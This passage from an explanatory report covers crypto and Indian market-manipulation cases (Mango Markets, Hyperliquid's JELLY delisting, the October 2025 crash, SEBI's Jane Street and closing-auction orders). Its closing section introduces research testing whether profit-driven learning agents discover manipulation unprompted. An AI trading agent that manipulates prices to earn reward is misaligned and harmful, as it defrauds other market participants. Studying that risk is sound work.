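On 23 May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three of Eisenberg's convictions. He vacated the two commodities charges because the trades had too little connection to New York for the court there to try them, which left open whether the trades were lawful. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud. Mango had no terms of service, and the judge found no evidence that its "borrow" function obliged anyone to repay. The platform had measured the collateral's value itself, so Eisenberg had not misrepresented it.

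The ruling does not go as far as "code is law". *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), a commentary by the law firm WilmerHale, points out that the court judged the alleged manipulation of MNGO on other platforms by its effect on the wider market, not by Mango's own design. The wire fraud result might also have been different on a platform whose written terms required repayment or banned manipulation.

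Prosecutors have appealed against the acquittal. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* summarises their brief, filed on 22 December 2025. They argued that the word "borrow" implies repayment and that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral. They also compared Mango's algorithm to the programs banks use to approve loans. The appeal court does not appear to have ruled yet. Eisenberg is serving a four-year sentence for possessing child sexual abuse material, which investigators found when they arrested him.

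### JELLY

Mango's software kept using its price feed until the platform's funds were gone. In March 2025, Hyperliquid, a larger platform, faced a similar attack and stopped using its feed.

Hyperliquid runs a perpetuals exchange on its own blockchain. The blockchain's operators, called validators, publish the spot prices that feed into the mark price. A pool of customers' money called HLP trades as a market maker and takes over liquidated positions that the order book cannot absorb.

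On 26 March a trader opened a short position of about $8 million in JELLYJELLY, a little-traded joke coin, according to Blockworks. The position went into liquidation and HLP took it over. The trader bought the coin on other exchanges, where modest orders moved its price a long way. HLP was short 392 million coins, so each one-cent rise in the price added $3.9 million to its loss. HLP's paper loss reached $13.5 million, according to Cryptonewz (2025), while the trader had a paper profit of $8.2 million.

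The validators then voted to delist the contract and settled every position at $0.0095, the price at which one of the trader's accounts had opened its short. FXStreet (2025) reported that HLP finished with a profit of $703,000. Cryptonewz gave the feed price at the time as $0.50, probably because of a misplaced decimal point, since a loss of $13.5 million on 392 million coins implies a price below five cents. Even with that correction, the validators settled the contract at about a fifth of the market price.

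The vote wiped out gains that customers who were long the coin had made under the published rules. The Defiant reported that Hyperliquid's foundation later refunded these customers as if the contract had settled at $0.037555, but excluded accounts it had flagged as suspicious. The contract therefore had two official final prices, one almost four times the other, depending on who held the position.

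A trading program with a perfect model of the price feed, margin formula and liquidation process could still have been wrong about what JELLY positions would pay. The rules also let validators replace the price, and no market data could predict how they would use that power. In this case it protected HLP's depositors from a manipulator, but the people who set the price also ran the platform that stood to lose. Hyperliquid later moved delisting votes onto its blockchain, so that a vote with enough support takes effect automatically. AMBCrypto reported that validators were also expected to announce their voting intentions in advance.

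Older exchanges have similar powers. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) describes how the London Metal Exchange cancelled a morning's nickel trades in March 2022, when soaring prices threatened to exhaust the resources it held against defaults.

### 10 October 2025

On Thursday 9 October 2025 China tightened its restrictions on rare earth exports, and on Friday the US announced large new tariffs on Chinese goods. American shares had their worst day in six months. Crypto traders had borrowed heavily after months of rising prices, and open interest in bitcoin futures and options exceeded $100 billion. Within 24 hours exchanges had liquidated more than $19 billion of positions, the most on record. Bitcoin fell 18% from its all-time high, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026).

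| UTC, 10 October | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:50 | Extreme volatility begins, by Binance's account |
| 21:16 to 21:27 | Hyperliquid liquidates $2.1 billion of positions and uses ADL repeatedly |
| 21:18 to 21:51 | Binance's internal transfer system slows down |
| 21:20 to 21:21 | Prices reach their low on Binance |
| 21:36 to 22:15 | Binance's reference prices for three collateral tokens go wrong |

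Buyers withdrew as forced selling increased. *When October Surprise Meets Crypto Liquidity Drought* (2025), by the crypto data firm Kaiko, showed that bitcoin order books on major exchanges looked empty for several minutes. The nearest meaningful bids were as much as 4% or 10% below the mid-price. Binance later said that market makers' automated risk controls had cut the firms' exposure as prices fell.

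Prices briefly collapsed on some of Binance's smaller spot markets, where the only remaining buy orders were ones that customers had placed as far back as 2019 and forgotten. In a statement of 13 October, reproduced in Deep News' *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* (2025), Binance said that its futures did not follow such prices because its mark price discounts or excludes abnormal ones. A mark price is meant to provide this protection, and nobody has shown that it failed to do so for Binance's main contracts; the failure was in the value of the collateral.

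Binance let customers pledge WBETH and BNSOL as collateral. These tokens represent ether and solana deposited with Binance to earn rewards, and Binance converts them back at an official ratio. It also accepted USDe, a dollar-pegged coin from Ethena Labs. Binance's index for WBETH gave a 20% weight to the token's price in dollars and an 80% weight to its price in ether multiplied by ether's price in dollars. All of these prices came from Binance's own markets, so a shortage of WBETH buyers there affected both parts of the index. BNSOL's index had the same fault.

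WBETH lost 80% in less than two minutes, and BNSOL lost 80% over the following seven minutes, according to *Crypto's Most Violent Flash Crash Yet* by Galaxy, a crypto investment firm. The table uses the Binance lows recorded in 1Token's *Binance Assets Depeg Amid Market Volatility*.

| Token | Low on Binance | What it represents | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| WBETH | $430.65 | One ether or slightly more; ether's low was $3,435 | 87% |
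| BNSOL | $34.90 | One solana or slightly more; solana's low was $168.79 | 79% |
| USDe | $0.65 | One dollar | 35% |

USDe's price barely moved on Curve, a large exchange for dollar-pegged coins. Ethena's founder said the company had redeemed more than $1 billion of USDe in a few hours without interruption. Buying USDe on Binance for 65 cents and redeeming it for a dollar would have earned traders a quick profit and lifted the price there. But Binance's internal transfers were slow, fees on the Ethereum network had jumped, and traders were unsure which exchanges were safe.

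The collateral of customers who had pledged the three tokens lost value. In cross-margin accounts, where one pool of collateral supports every position, the shortfall could trigger the liquidation of positions unrelated to the tokens. Liquidated tokens were then sold in the same thin market that supplied the index's prices.

Binance (2025) announced on 6 October, four days before the crash, that it would change the index to value WBETH and BNSOL by their official conversion ratios, to reduce the risk of such a gap. On 11 October it brought the change forward to take effect that day.

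### Who paid

Within a day, Binance paid $283 million to customers who had been liquidated because of tokens they held as collateral between 21:36 and 22:16. Traders liquidated in the general fall before 21:36 were not eligible for these payments. The Block (2025) reported that Binance paid customers the difference between their liquidation price and the market price at midnight. By January 2026, total compensation to users had passed $328 million. Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026) put Binance's total offers to customers and businesses at about $600 million.

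Winning traders also lost profits through ADL. Several exchanges used it that night, but Hyperliquid's records are public and have been studied most closely. Chitra compared the positions it closed with the minimum needed to cover the bankrupt accounts' losses. He estimated that winners gave up $45.0 million to $51.7 million more profit than necessary, which corresponds to about $650 million of closed positions. The comparison suggests that Binance overused ADL far more. By the end of November, Binance's open interest had recovered but Hyperliquid's was still down by nearly half, which some traders blamed on Hyperliquid's aggressive ADL.

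Chitra proved that no ADL rule can guarantee the exchange's solvency, its future revenue and fairness to traders together. By his measures, the fairest method is to take the same proportion from every winner, which a few smaller platforms do. This spreads the loss more widely than a ranking, which can close one hedger's whole position and leave another's untouched.

### An outside shock or a flawed price

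Binance has always blamed the crash on outside events. In January 2026 it said that about 75% of the day's liquidations happened before its index went wrong, according to Cryptonewz's *Binance pins crypto's worst-ever liquidation day on macro risks, not exchange failure* (2026). Star Xu, the chief executive of its rival OKX, blamed Binance's promotion of USDe. CoinGecko says the promotion offered a 12% annual yield and let customers use the coin as collateral. A customer could buy USDe, pledge it, borrow dollars and buy more. If the exchange lends 80 cents against each dollar of USDe, repeating these steps turns $100 into up to $500 of USDe, and a 20% fall in its price then wipes out the customer's $100.

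Xu accepted that bitcoin began falling about 30 minutes before USDe lost its peg, but argued that the market would probably have stabilised there if the borrowing had not amplified the fall. Haseeb Qureshi, a partner at the investment firm Dragonfly, called the story "ridiculous". According to Unchained, he pointed out that liquidations were well under way before USDe came under stress and that it lost its peg on only one exchange, whereas a system-wide trigger would have shown up everywhere. Evgeny Gaevoy, who runs the trading firm Wintermute, also thought outside news had started the crash.

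The order of events supports Qureshi. Binance's index went wrong 15 minutes after prices reached their low, so it cannot have caused the fall to that low. Those times come from Binance, which has an interest in them, but Xu also says that bitcoin fell first. Xu's claim about what would otherwise have happened is much harder to test, and he runs a competitor to Binance.

The index did cause losses of its own. By Binance's figures, a quarter of the day's liquidations came after 21:36, though some of those would have happened anyway. According to The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?*, Qureshi had written in October that Binance's poorly built oracle caused USDe's fall. This is consistent with his later view, because the bad index could have ruined people who had pledged the three tokens even if it did not start the crash. The transfer system is harder to dismiss as a cause of the crash, because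 it began to slow at 21:18, two minutes before the low, when customers needed to add collateral and traders needed to move money to the exchange with the lowest prices. Binance says the slowdown did not drive the wider market, and it has compensated the users affected.

Binance now ignores the market prices of WBETH and BNSOL when it values them, and The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025) reported that the exchange would put a soft floor under its reference price for USDe. These changes would have prevented most of the collateral liquidations on 10 October, but they also recreate part of the weakness at Mango. If a token really loses its value while the exchange keeps its price fixed, anyone can buy it cheaply, pledge it at that fixed price, borrow more than it cost and never repay.

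*When the Peg Breaks* (2026) calls this trade oracle arbitrage and measures its effects on DeFi lending. When a dollar-pegged coin called xUSD failed in 2025, the total loss was $256.4 million, of which $229.3 million fell on depositors in lending markets that accepted xUSD as collateral. Borrowers bear the loss through liquidation if the collateral price follows the market, and depositors bear it if the price stays fixed. Which is better depends on whether a low market price is a temporary distortion or reflects what the coin is worth. A fixed ratio is safer for WBETH, which Binance itself promises to convert, than for a coin that depends on another company's ability to redeem it.

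### The claim that AI bots caused it

Software carried out most of the forced trades in the crash, which is often blamed on AI trading bots. But the systems involved don't need a model that learns or reads the news. An exchange's liquidation engine compares two numbers, ADL works down a ranked list, and a market maker's risk control cancels orders when a limit is reached. Galaxy compared the crash with the one of May 2010, long before today's AI, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and the S&P 500 lost nearly 10% in about half an hour.

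On DeFi lending platforms, outside traders called liquidators compete to close, for a profit, loans that no longer have enough collateral. *Signals and Spoils* (2026) collected the 10 October liquidations on one such platform, Aave, across four blockchains. It counted 886 on Arbitrum and found the strongest competition on Base. The records show which accounts acted and what they earned, but not what kind of program controlled each account.

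*AIDA* (2026) offers the best evidence that AI plays some part. It compared on-chain trading during outages of AI services with trading at similar times on other days. In one comparison there were 165 liquidations during the outages, against about 747 expected. Fewer liquidators were active, and each closed fewer loans. This is consistent with some liquidators relying on AI services. But nobody can liquidate a loan until prices have fallen far enough, so outages that coincided with calm markets would give the same result. Cloud computing failures can also cause AI outages while stopping ordinary bots, though *AIDA* tried to screen these out. Even taken at face value, the result shows only that AI helps some people carry out liquidations, not that it created the leverage or started the selling in October 2025.

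*Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* examined how a machine-learning strategy performed in the crash. The strategy was the researchers' own, so the results show how one such program would respond to a collapse but provide no evidence about the programs other firms were running.

The missing data matter more than any of these studies. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), which compared seven crypto crashes, noted that Binance no longer publishes records of individual liquidations, so it used daily totals and indirect measures instead. Hyperliquid's trades are public, but they are listed by account address, which does not show whether a person, a fixed program or an AI model placed the order.

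## India's expiry days, 2023 to 2026

India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), can match each order on an exchange to a named client and compare it with the options that client holds, which researchers who study Hyperliquid's records cannot do. SEBI has used this power in two cases involving days when share index options expired. In one, it accuses the American trading firm Jane Street of manipulating indexes between 2023 and 2025, when expiring contracts settled on a half-hour average of share prices. The other concerns 13 August 2026, ten days after India began using a closing auction to settle expiring contracts. SEBI's findings in both cases are provisional.

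### Few shares, many options

SEBI issued its interim order against Jane Street on 3 July 2025, and the National Stock Exchange of India (2025) sent it to members as *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street*. SEBI's argument begins with the size of the options market. Options on Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares, expired every week. The table shows turnover on one expiry day, 17 January 2024, with options converted into the amount of the index that carries the same risk.

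| Market | Turnover on 17 January 2024 |
|---|---|
| The 12 bank shares | ₹292 billion |
| Futures on those shares | ₹436 billion |
| Bank Nifty futures | ₹326 billion |
| Bank Nifty options | ₹103 trillion |

Options turnover was 353 times share turnover and 98 times the combined turnover of shares and futures. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, but only 4,675 traded all three of the index's largest shares. Most option traders therefore took the index as a signal from a market they did not trade in.

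SEBI attributed the popularity of options to leverage. Buying a ₹100 share takes ₹100 outright, or perhaps ₹20 of collateral through a future. One day before expiry, calls on two such shares at a strike of ₹100 might cost ₹1 in total, and they initially gain or lose about as much as one share. The buyer can lose only the ₹1. Someone with enough money to move the 12 shares can therefore affect a far larger sum in options.

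### The trades SEBI objected to

SEBI alleged that Jane Street used two methods. In one, the firm bought large amounts of bank shares and futures on some mornings, which lifted the index. This made calls more expensive and puts cheaper, so the firm could sell calls and buy puts on better terms. Later in the day it sold the shares and futures, the index fell, and its options position gained.

SEBI called the other method "extended marking the close". It meant trading heavily in shares and futures late on expiry day, in the direction that favoured the firm's options. TradingHub's *An Analysis of SEBI's Jane Street Order (Part 1)* notes that weekly options settled on average share prices at that time. To move an average, a trader has to keep buying or selling for longer, as Amaranth did in natural gas.

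The morning method depends less on the settlement window. The firm profits if the index ends the day lower than it was when the firm took its options position, even if the firm does nothing unusual in the last half hour. Expiry still helps because the options pay out without a trade, whereas buying back a huge options position in the market would raise the price against the trader.

SEBI named 21 expiry days, 18 in Bank Nifty and three in the broader Nifty index. It classified 15 of them under the morning method and six under the closing method.

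### 17 January 2024

The most profitable of these days was 17 January 2024. According to SEBI, Jane Street bought a net ₹43.7 billion or so of Bank Nifty shares and futures before noon. Over the same hours it built an options position equivalent to being short about ₹321 billion of the index, which would gain if the index fell. It then sold the shares and futures over the rest of the day.

The options position was about seven times the size of the firm's purchases of shares and futures. If the exposure had stayed constant, a 1% fall in the index would have earned the firm ₹3.2 billion on the options and cost it ₹437 million on the purchases. SEBI calculated that the firm made about ₹7.35 billion on Bank Nifty options that day and lost about ₹616 million on the shares and futures.

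The same imbalance appears in the firm's results over a longer period. From January 2023 to March 2025 the Jane Street companies made ₹433 billion on index options and lost ₹77 billion on shares, stock futures and index futures. Including a small gain on stock options, their total profit was ₹365 billion, or about $4.3 billion at the July 2025 exchange rate. Bank Nifty options accounted for 40% of the index options profit.

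SEBI stressed that profits alone do not indicate wrongdoing and that it had used them only to choose days for closer study. The losses are also weak evidence of wrongdoing, because any firm that hedges options with shares or futures will tend to lose on the hedge when the options do well.

### Arbitrage or deception

Jane Street says that SEBI mistook ordinary index arbitrage for manipulation. In an example from SEBI's order, a share costs ₹100 and the right to sell it at ₹110 costs ₹6. A trader who buys both for ₹106 is certain to receive at least ₹110. In the index version, the trader buys shares and takes a bearish position in options. SEBI described the same trades in its account of 17 January, so their direction does not show whether the trader was arbitraging or manipulating.

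An arbitrageur needs the two sides of the trade to be roughly equal in size, because any excess is a bet on the index. By SEBI's figures, about six-sevenths of Jane Street's options position was excess. This is strong evidence that the firm was doing more than arbitrage, but betting that the index will fall is legal. To prove manipulation, SEBI also has to show that the firm's purchases raised the index and that it bought for that purpose.

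On the first of these points, Outlook Business' *Market Probe Escalates* reports that Jane Street's appeal cites a favourable analysis of 11 December 2024 by SEBI's own surveillance department. The department divided trading into 53 periods and in 48 of them could not establish that Jane Street's trading had the alleged effect. Kochuveedan (2026), in *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, attributes the 48 figure to a National Stock Exchange report from November 2024. Both inquiries covered January 2023 to April 2024, which overlaps with much of the period in SEBI's order.

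The failure to establish an effect in 48 periods suggests that the evidence is harder to interpret than the order implies, because two sets of specialists examined many of the same dates before SEBI set up the team that reached the opposite conclusion. It does not show that there was no effect in those periods, and five other periods remain.

Darius Khambata, the firm's lawyer, also told the tribunal that bank shares had risen while Jane Street was selling, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a share can rise despite heavy selling if others are buying more, and the selling will still have held its price down. The important question is where the price would have been without the firm's orders, and the two experts in the Vega case disagree about the same question.

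In April 2024 newspapers reported that Jane Street was suing over the theft of a secret strategy for Indian options, which led SEBI to look at the firm's trades. In February 2025 the exchange, on SEBI's instructions, sent the firm a caution letter about large positions and certain trading patterns. SEBI observed very large options positions again in May, and in July it issued an order barring four Jane Street companies from the market until they deposited ₹48.4 billion, its estimate of their unlawful gains.

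Jane Street said it was "beyond disappointed", according to Outlook Business' *Jane Street to Reportedly Challenge Sebi's Ban From Indian Securities Market*. It deposited the money on 14 July 2025, which lifted the ban, but had not resumed trading in India by October 2026.

In September 2025 Jane Street appealed to the Securities Appellate Tribunal against SEBI's refusal to hand over certain documents, not against the order itself. According to Asianet Newsable, the tribunal told SEBI to explain the refusal and to pause its hearings with the firm, which delayed any final decision.

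A year later the two sides were still disputing access to documents. Jane Street wanted the trade logs with the names of counterparties, SEBI's correspondence with the exchange, and the complaint that led to the new team. VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking 'absurd' amount of data* (2026) reports that SEBI's counsel, Gaurav Joshi, called the requests "absurd" at a hearing and said that SEBI had already supplied 10 gigabytes of data and that the firm had never replied to the order. SEBI had not issued formal charges because it was still investigating. Business Standard's *SAT seeks details of documents Sebi shared with Jane Street beyond duty* (2026) reports that on 7 October 2026 the tribunal asked SEBI to list what it had shared beyond its legal duty, and that the hearing was due to continue the next day.

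### From an average to an auction

On 3 August 2026 India introduced a closing auction for shares that have derivatives. SEBI (2026) had announced it in a January circular after two rounds of public consultation. The auction set each share's closing price. From that date, expiring index contracts settled at the index's closing price, which was calculated from its shares' closing prices. Previously, they had settled at an index value calculated from each share's VWAP between 15:00 and 15:30.

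Ordinary trading in the shares stopped at 15:15. Over the next five minutes the exchange calculated a reference price for each share. Orders for the auction opened at 15:20 and closed at a random moment between 15:28 and 15:30, so that nobody could be sure of acting last. Traders could bid up to 3% above the reference price or offer down to 3% below it. They could cancel limit orders, which name the worst price the trader will accept. By 15:35 the exchange had to find the price at which the most shares would trade.

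As orders came in during the auction, the exchange published an indicative price and the buy and sell quantities for each share, along with an indicative level for the index. Expiring index options kept trading throughout. Because the shares no longer traded continuously, the indicative index was the best guide to what those options would pay.

To see how the price forms, suppose the reference price is ₹100. Four buyers each want 1,000 shares, at limits of ₹98, ₹99, ₹100 and ₹101, and four sellers each offer 1,000, at ₹99, ₹100, ₹101 and ₹102. Then somebody bids for another 2,000 at ₹103, the top of the band.

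| Price | Shares offered | Shares wanted before | Trades before | Shares wanted after | Trades after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ₹99 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| ₹100 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| ₹101 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| ₹102 | 4,000 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The price rises from ₹100 to ₹101. The new buyer pays ₹101, not ₹103, because everyone in the auction trades at the same price. If he cancels before the close, the indicative price drops back to ₹100 and he pays nothing.

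The auction also changes the cost of pushing the price. In a simple model where each unit bought raises the price by k, a trader who buys gradually pays, on average, only half the final increase per unit. In an auction he pays the full increase on every unit. If he holds N contracts and buys q units, his profit is k(Nq − q²), which peaks at kN²/4 when q is N/2. With the same k, that is half the maximum profit when a contract settles on the last price, and twice the maximum when it settles on an average and the trader buys evenly. But k may differ, because an auction with many orders can absorb large trades with little effect, while the price in a nearly empty one moves a long way on small orders.

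### 13 August 2026

Weekly options on the Sensex expired on 13 August. The Sensex is an index of 30 shares on the BSE, the smaller of India's two main stock exchanges. On 19 August SEBI issued an order against two firms: Copthall Mauritius Investment, a foreign investor in Indian shares, and Mansi Share and Stock Broking, an Indian broker. The Metropolitan Stock Exchange of India (2026) circulated the order as *SEBI Ex-Parte Interim Order in the matter of manipulative trades during CAS*. According to Outlook Business, it was SEBI's first order over alleged manipulation of the new auction.

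| Time | Indicative Sensex | Orders |
|---|---|---|
| 15:15 | 77,830 (reference) | |
| 15:20:03 to 15:20:06 | Falls 451 points | SEBI is still examining these |
| 15:20:41 to 15:20:43 | 77,661 to 78,023 (+362) | Copthall bids for ₹666 million of shares |
| 15:21:03 to 15:24:07 | 77,991 to 77,708 | Mansi offers shares at low prices |
| 15:24:08 to 15:24:20 | 77,708 to 77,841 (+133) | Copthall bids for another ₹1.27 billion |
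| 15:25:49 to 15:26:17 | 77,788 to 78,193 (+405) | Mansi cancels ₹1.43 billion of offers; Copthall bids for another ₹981 million |
| 15:26:21 | | Copthall cancels the last ₹981 million |
| Close of the auction | 78,080 (final) | |

The three jumps were all in the indicative price, and much of each one later disappeared. The final price was 250 points, or 0.32%, above the reference price. SEBI compared the Sensex with the Nifty, which fell 0.16% that day, and estimated that without the two firms' orders the Sensex would have closed at about 77,840, which is 240 points lower. The two indexes hold different shares and need not move together, but SEBI's estimate is more credible because it is only ten points from the reference price.

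Copthall placed its first 32 orders in a single second, 15:20:42, covering all 30 shares at limit prices about 3% above their reference prices. These orders made up 99.9% of the value of limit bids entered during the first jump. Copthall accounted for 96% during the second jump and 85% during the third. Mansi entered sell orders in eight shares, many of them 2.5% or more below the reference price, and withdrew all of them in four seconds.

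SEBI did not allege that the two firms were working together. Copthall gained from a higher index and Mansi from a lower one, and for several minutes their orders partly offset each other. When Mansi withdrew, few orders remained to offset Copthall's earlier bids, and the index rose by 233 points.

### What the firms stood to gain

Copthall held calls and had sold puts in equal numbers at three strikes. A long call and a short put at the same strike together gain one rupee for every point the index rises, whatever the strike. Copthall had 123,400 such pairs, so 240 extra points were worth ₹29.6 million. SEBI estimated Copthall's extra cost on the shares at ₹5.7 million, which leaves a net gain of about ₹24 million, or roughly $250,000.

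The sums are much smaller than Jane Street's, which is the more worrying feature of the case. Copthall bought ₹1.9 billion of Sensex shares in the BSE auction, 87% of all purchases, so the whole auction in those shares came to about ₹2.2 billion, or $23 million. Copthall's own options covered ₹9.6 billion of the index, more than four times that total. Few contracts in the earlier cases depended on so little trading.

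In a single-price auction, a buyer can set a high limit to make sure an order fills and still pay only the final price. This could explain the bids 3% above the reference price, for which SEBI saw no economic reason. A fund may also have an innocent reason to buy a whole index at any price. If it holds calls and short puts as a substitute for shares, it may want to replace them with real shares when they expire. If it buys the shares at the price that settles the options, its gain on the options offsets any overpayment for the shares. The exchange Cboe offered a similar explanation for spikes in the VIX.

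This explanation fits Copthall only partly. To be indifferent to the price, it would have needed to buy about ₹9.6 billion of shares in the BSE auction, but it bought only a fifth of that. It bought another ₹10.3 billion on the National Stock Exchange that day, which may have been part of the same plan, but those purchases did not determine the Sensex. Replacing options with shares also doesn't explain why it bid for ₹981 million of shares and cancelled seven seconds later. SEBI suggested that the index had already risen far enough, and that these last bids had added only 66 points.

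Mansi sold puts it owned while its low offers were holding the indicative index down, so its gain did not depend on the final price. It received ₹7.16 million for the puts, which expired worthless minutes later. Anyone who bought them in reliance on the published index lost the full amount they paid. Mansi cancelled orders for 99% of the shares it had offered, so it probably did not intend to sell those shares.

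SEBI's estimate of Mansi's gain is less reliable, because it assumes the puts would have been worthless without Mansi's orders. They were worthless at the final price of 78,080, but SEBI blames Copthall for that price. At SEBI's fair price of 77,840, the puts with strikes of 77,900 and 78,000 would have paid Mansi ₹9.65 million, more than it received by selling them. SEBI also left out a loss of ₹715,000 on other puts that Mansi bought and sold during the same five minutes. Neither objection changes the pattern of cancelled orders.

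SEBI issued the order without hearing either firm and gave them 21 days to reply or ask for a hearing. It impounded the alleged gains and barred both from the market until they deposited the money. The ban on taking part in closing auctions stays in force until SEBI decides otherwise.

### Whether algorithms were involved

SEBI's August order contains no finding that an algorithm placed any of the orders. Nobody could type 32 orders into 30 different shares in one second, so Copthall must have used software to send them. But a person can prepare a list of orders and send it with one click, and the order log would look the same.

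Mansi's orders look more like manual work. It offered exactly 100,000 shares of Reliance at ₹1,275, exactly 100,000 of State Bank of India at ₹1,045 and 100,000 of Infosys at ₹1,150. It entered its orders in the eight stocks one after another over nearly four minutes, with gaps of several seconds to more than a minute. It cancelled them much faster, probably with a function that withdraws many orders at once.

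Newspapers describe Jane Street as an algorithmic or high-frequency trading firm, and software very likely handled most of its Indian orders. SEBI's accusation, however, concerns the firm's positions and their timing. People could have designed the trades and left the execution to programs, as at Optiver. Nothing made public in either Indian case shows that a program pushed a price without people having planned it.

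### Retrain the software or change the rule

Prices also swung during the auction on later expiry days, including 27 August and 15 and 29 September. The September dates were Tuesdays, when Nifty contracts expire, so the swings were not limited to the BSE. Traders complained that a few large orders could now determine what their options paid. An exchange chief answered that traders should retrain their algorithms for the new system.

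He had a point about software that still assumed the old rule. Under the half-hour average, two-thirds of the settlement window had passed by 15:20 on an expiry day, so if the index then rose by 300 points and stayed there, the settlement price would rise by only about 100. Under the auction, it would rise by the full 300. A hedging program still using the average would therefore have held about a third of the hedge it needed, whereas in the Hong Kong example the hedge was too large.

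Better software could also have made Mansi's alleged trade less profitable. A program designed to account for the possibility that traders will cancel auction orders would not pay much for a put just because the indicative index had dropped. It might also sell shares when somebody bids 3% too much for all 30 Sensex shares. The Sensex was 240 points above the level implied by the Nifty, so a firm that sold shares in one exchange's auction and bought them in the other's could have earned the difference and narrowed it. The firm would have had to commit to orders in both auctions before knowing either price, but software can learn to assess that risk.

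Retraining helps much less against a purchase that stays in the auction until the end. Copthall's alleged gain came from the final price, and better forecasts by other traders do not change what the options pay. Retraining also does nothing for the many people who trade options by hand.

Another group blamed the use of auction prices to settle options. It argued that the auction might be a good way to set closing prices for shares, but that too few shares traded in it for those prices to also settle options worth many times as much. The Sensex figures for 13 August support this.

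Others wanted to keep the link and restrict cancellation. They warned that separate rules would give India two closing prices, one for shares and one for expiring contracts. Someone who owns shares and has sold futures against them can exit both positions at the same price if they settle in the same auction. If the futures settle on an average instead, he has to sell his shares gradually over the half hour to match it, or accept the risk that the two prices differ. A ban on cancelling orders would have stopped Mansi's alleged trade and Copthall's last set of bids. But it would not have affected Copthall's first two sets, worth about ₹1.9 billion, which appear to have traded almost in full.

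India's rule change on 3 August resembles a natural experiment, like Polymarket's switch eleven days later to settling on an average, but its results are less certain. Dai and colleagues could compare thousands of five-minute contracts before and after Polymarket's change. India had only a few expiry days under the auction, and traders were still learning the system. Jane Street, which had held by far the largest options positions on expiry days, had also left the market a year earlier.

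The old half-hour average was apparently vulnerable too. SEBI alleges that Jane Street pushed prices near the close on six days when contracts settled on that average. Doing so seems to have required a firm that could trade tens of billions of rupees, whereas ₹1.9 billion of purchases was allegedly enough on 13 August.

SEBI also argued in its August order that the auction makes manipulation easier to detect. It acted within six days of 13 August, whereas it took 15 months to issue an order after the first press reports about Jane Street. It acted faster this time partly because few people were bidding, which made the large orders both easy to find and effective.

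### Back to the average

On 3 September, one month after the auction began, SEBI announced a review of derivatives settlement, which it acknowledged was a significant area of complaint, and promised a consultation paper in about a week. According to Free Press Journal's *SEBI Proposes Changes To Closing Auction Session, Revises Derivatives Settlement Rules*, the paper proposed new ways to calculate the expiry price. It also proposed ending the indicative index but keeping the indicative prices of individual shares. SEBI took comments until 3 October. On 5 October, VCCircle's *SEBI to partly reverse derivative settlement rules after pushback* (2026) carried a Reuters report that SEBI would probably stop using auction prices to settle derivatives.

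SEBI confirmed on 15 October that expiry-day settlement will still use the 30-minute volume-weighted average price (VWAP), according to Prokerala's *SEBI revises closing auction timings, retains 30-minute VWAP for expiry-day settlement* (2026). The auction will still set the closing price of shares, but on a new timetable.

| | From 3 August 2026 | From 7 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trading in shares ends | 15:15 | 15:30 |
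| Calculation of reference price | 15:15 to 15:20 | 15:30 to 15:31 |
| Auction orders | 15:20 to between 15:28 and 15:30 | 15:31 to between 15:38 and 15:40 |
| Expiring index options | Trade during the auction | Stop trading at 15:30 |
| Expiring contracts settle on | Auction price | VWAP from 15:00 to 15:30 |

Traders will be able to place, change or cancel market orders, which accept any price, only until 15:36. Prokerala's *SEBI's revised closing-auction rules to reshape F&O trading from Dec 7* (2026) says the aim is to reduce settlement-related price distortions and volatility caused by sharp moves in the auction. Analysts quoted in Business Standard's *Sebi's CAS changes may revive participation on expiry days* (2026) expect the greater certainty to bring traders back on expiry days.

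The lawyer Venugopal (2026), in *Taming Final Bell*, examined the separation of the two prices and stressed that markets need sound price formation at the close. One drawback of separation is that traders who hedge expiring contracts will now do most of their business before 15:30, which takes orders away from the auction used to value India's mutual funds.

The new timetable removes both of the opportunities SEBI described in August for manipulating expiring index options. The options' settlement price will be fixed before the auction begins, so bids in the auction cannot change it. Nobody will be able to sell the options during the auction, so a manipulator cannot use a false indicative price to sell them for more.

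Index options with later expiry dates remain exposed because they will trade until 15:45 on ordinary days, throughout the auction. The new restrictions on cancelling cover only market orders, so a trader could still place low offers in the shares, sell puts while the indicative prices are down, and then cancel the offers. The effect should be weaker, since these options do not settle on that day's auction. Ending publication of the indicative index would make the move harder for a person watching a screen to see, but a program could still calculate the index from the indicative prices of its 30 shares.

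## Learning agents that discover manipulation in simulated markets

The traders at Optiver and Amaranth decided to push a price, and software at most helped them do it. A firm can also give a program the sole goal of making a profit and let it work out its own strategy. Several groups of researchers have tested whether such a program will discover manipulation without being told to. They use simulated markets because real market data do not show what kind of program placed each order.

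### Learning by trial and reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by letting it act and scoring the results. At each step the agent observes a state, such as the price, the time left and the number of shares it holds. It chooses an action, such as buying 100 shares, and receives a reward, such as the money it made. Early in training it often acts at random, which is called exploration. Later it relies more on the actions that have earned the most reward. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) contrasts these agents with older trading algorithms, which follow instructions that people wrote.

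A simple version, Q-learning, keeps a table with an estimate, Q, of the long-run profit from each action in each state. After every action the agent updates one entry:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next state)

The weight α sets how much the latest result counts, and γ sets how much future rewards count. If the old estimate is 10, the latest result is worth 20 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 11. A dollar earned by moving the price counts the same in the formula as a dollar earned from a good forecast.

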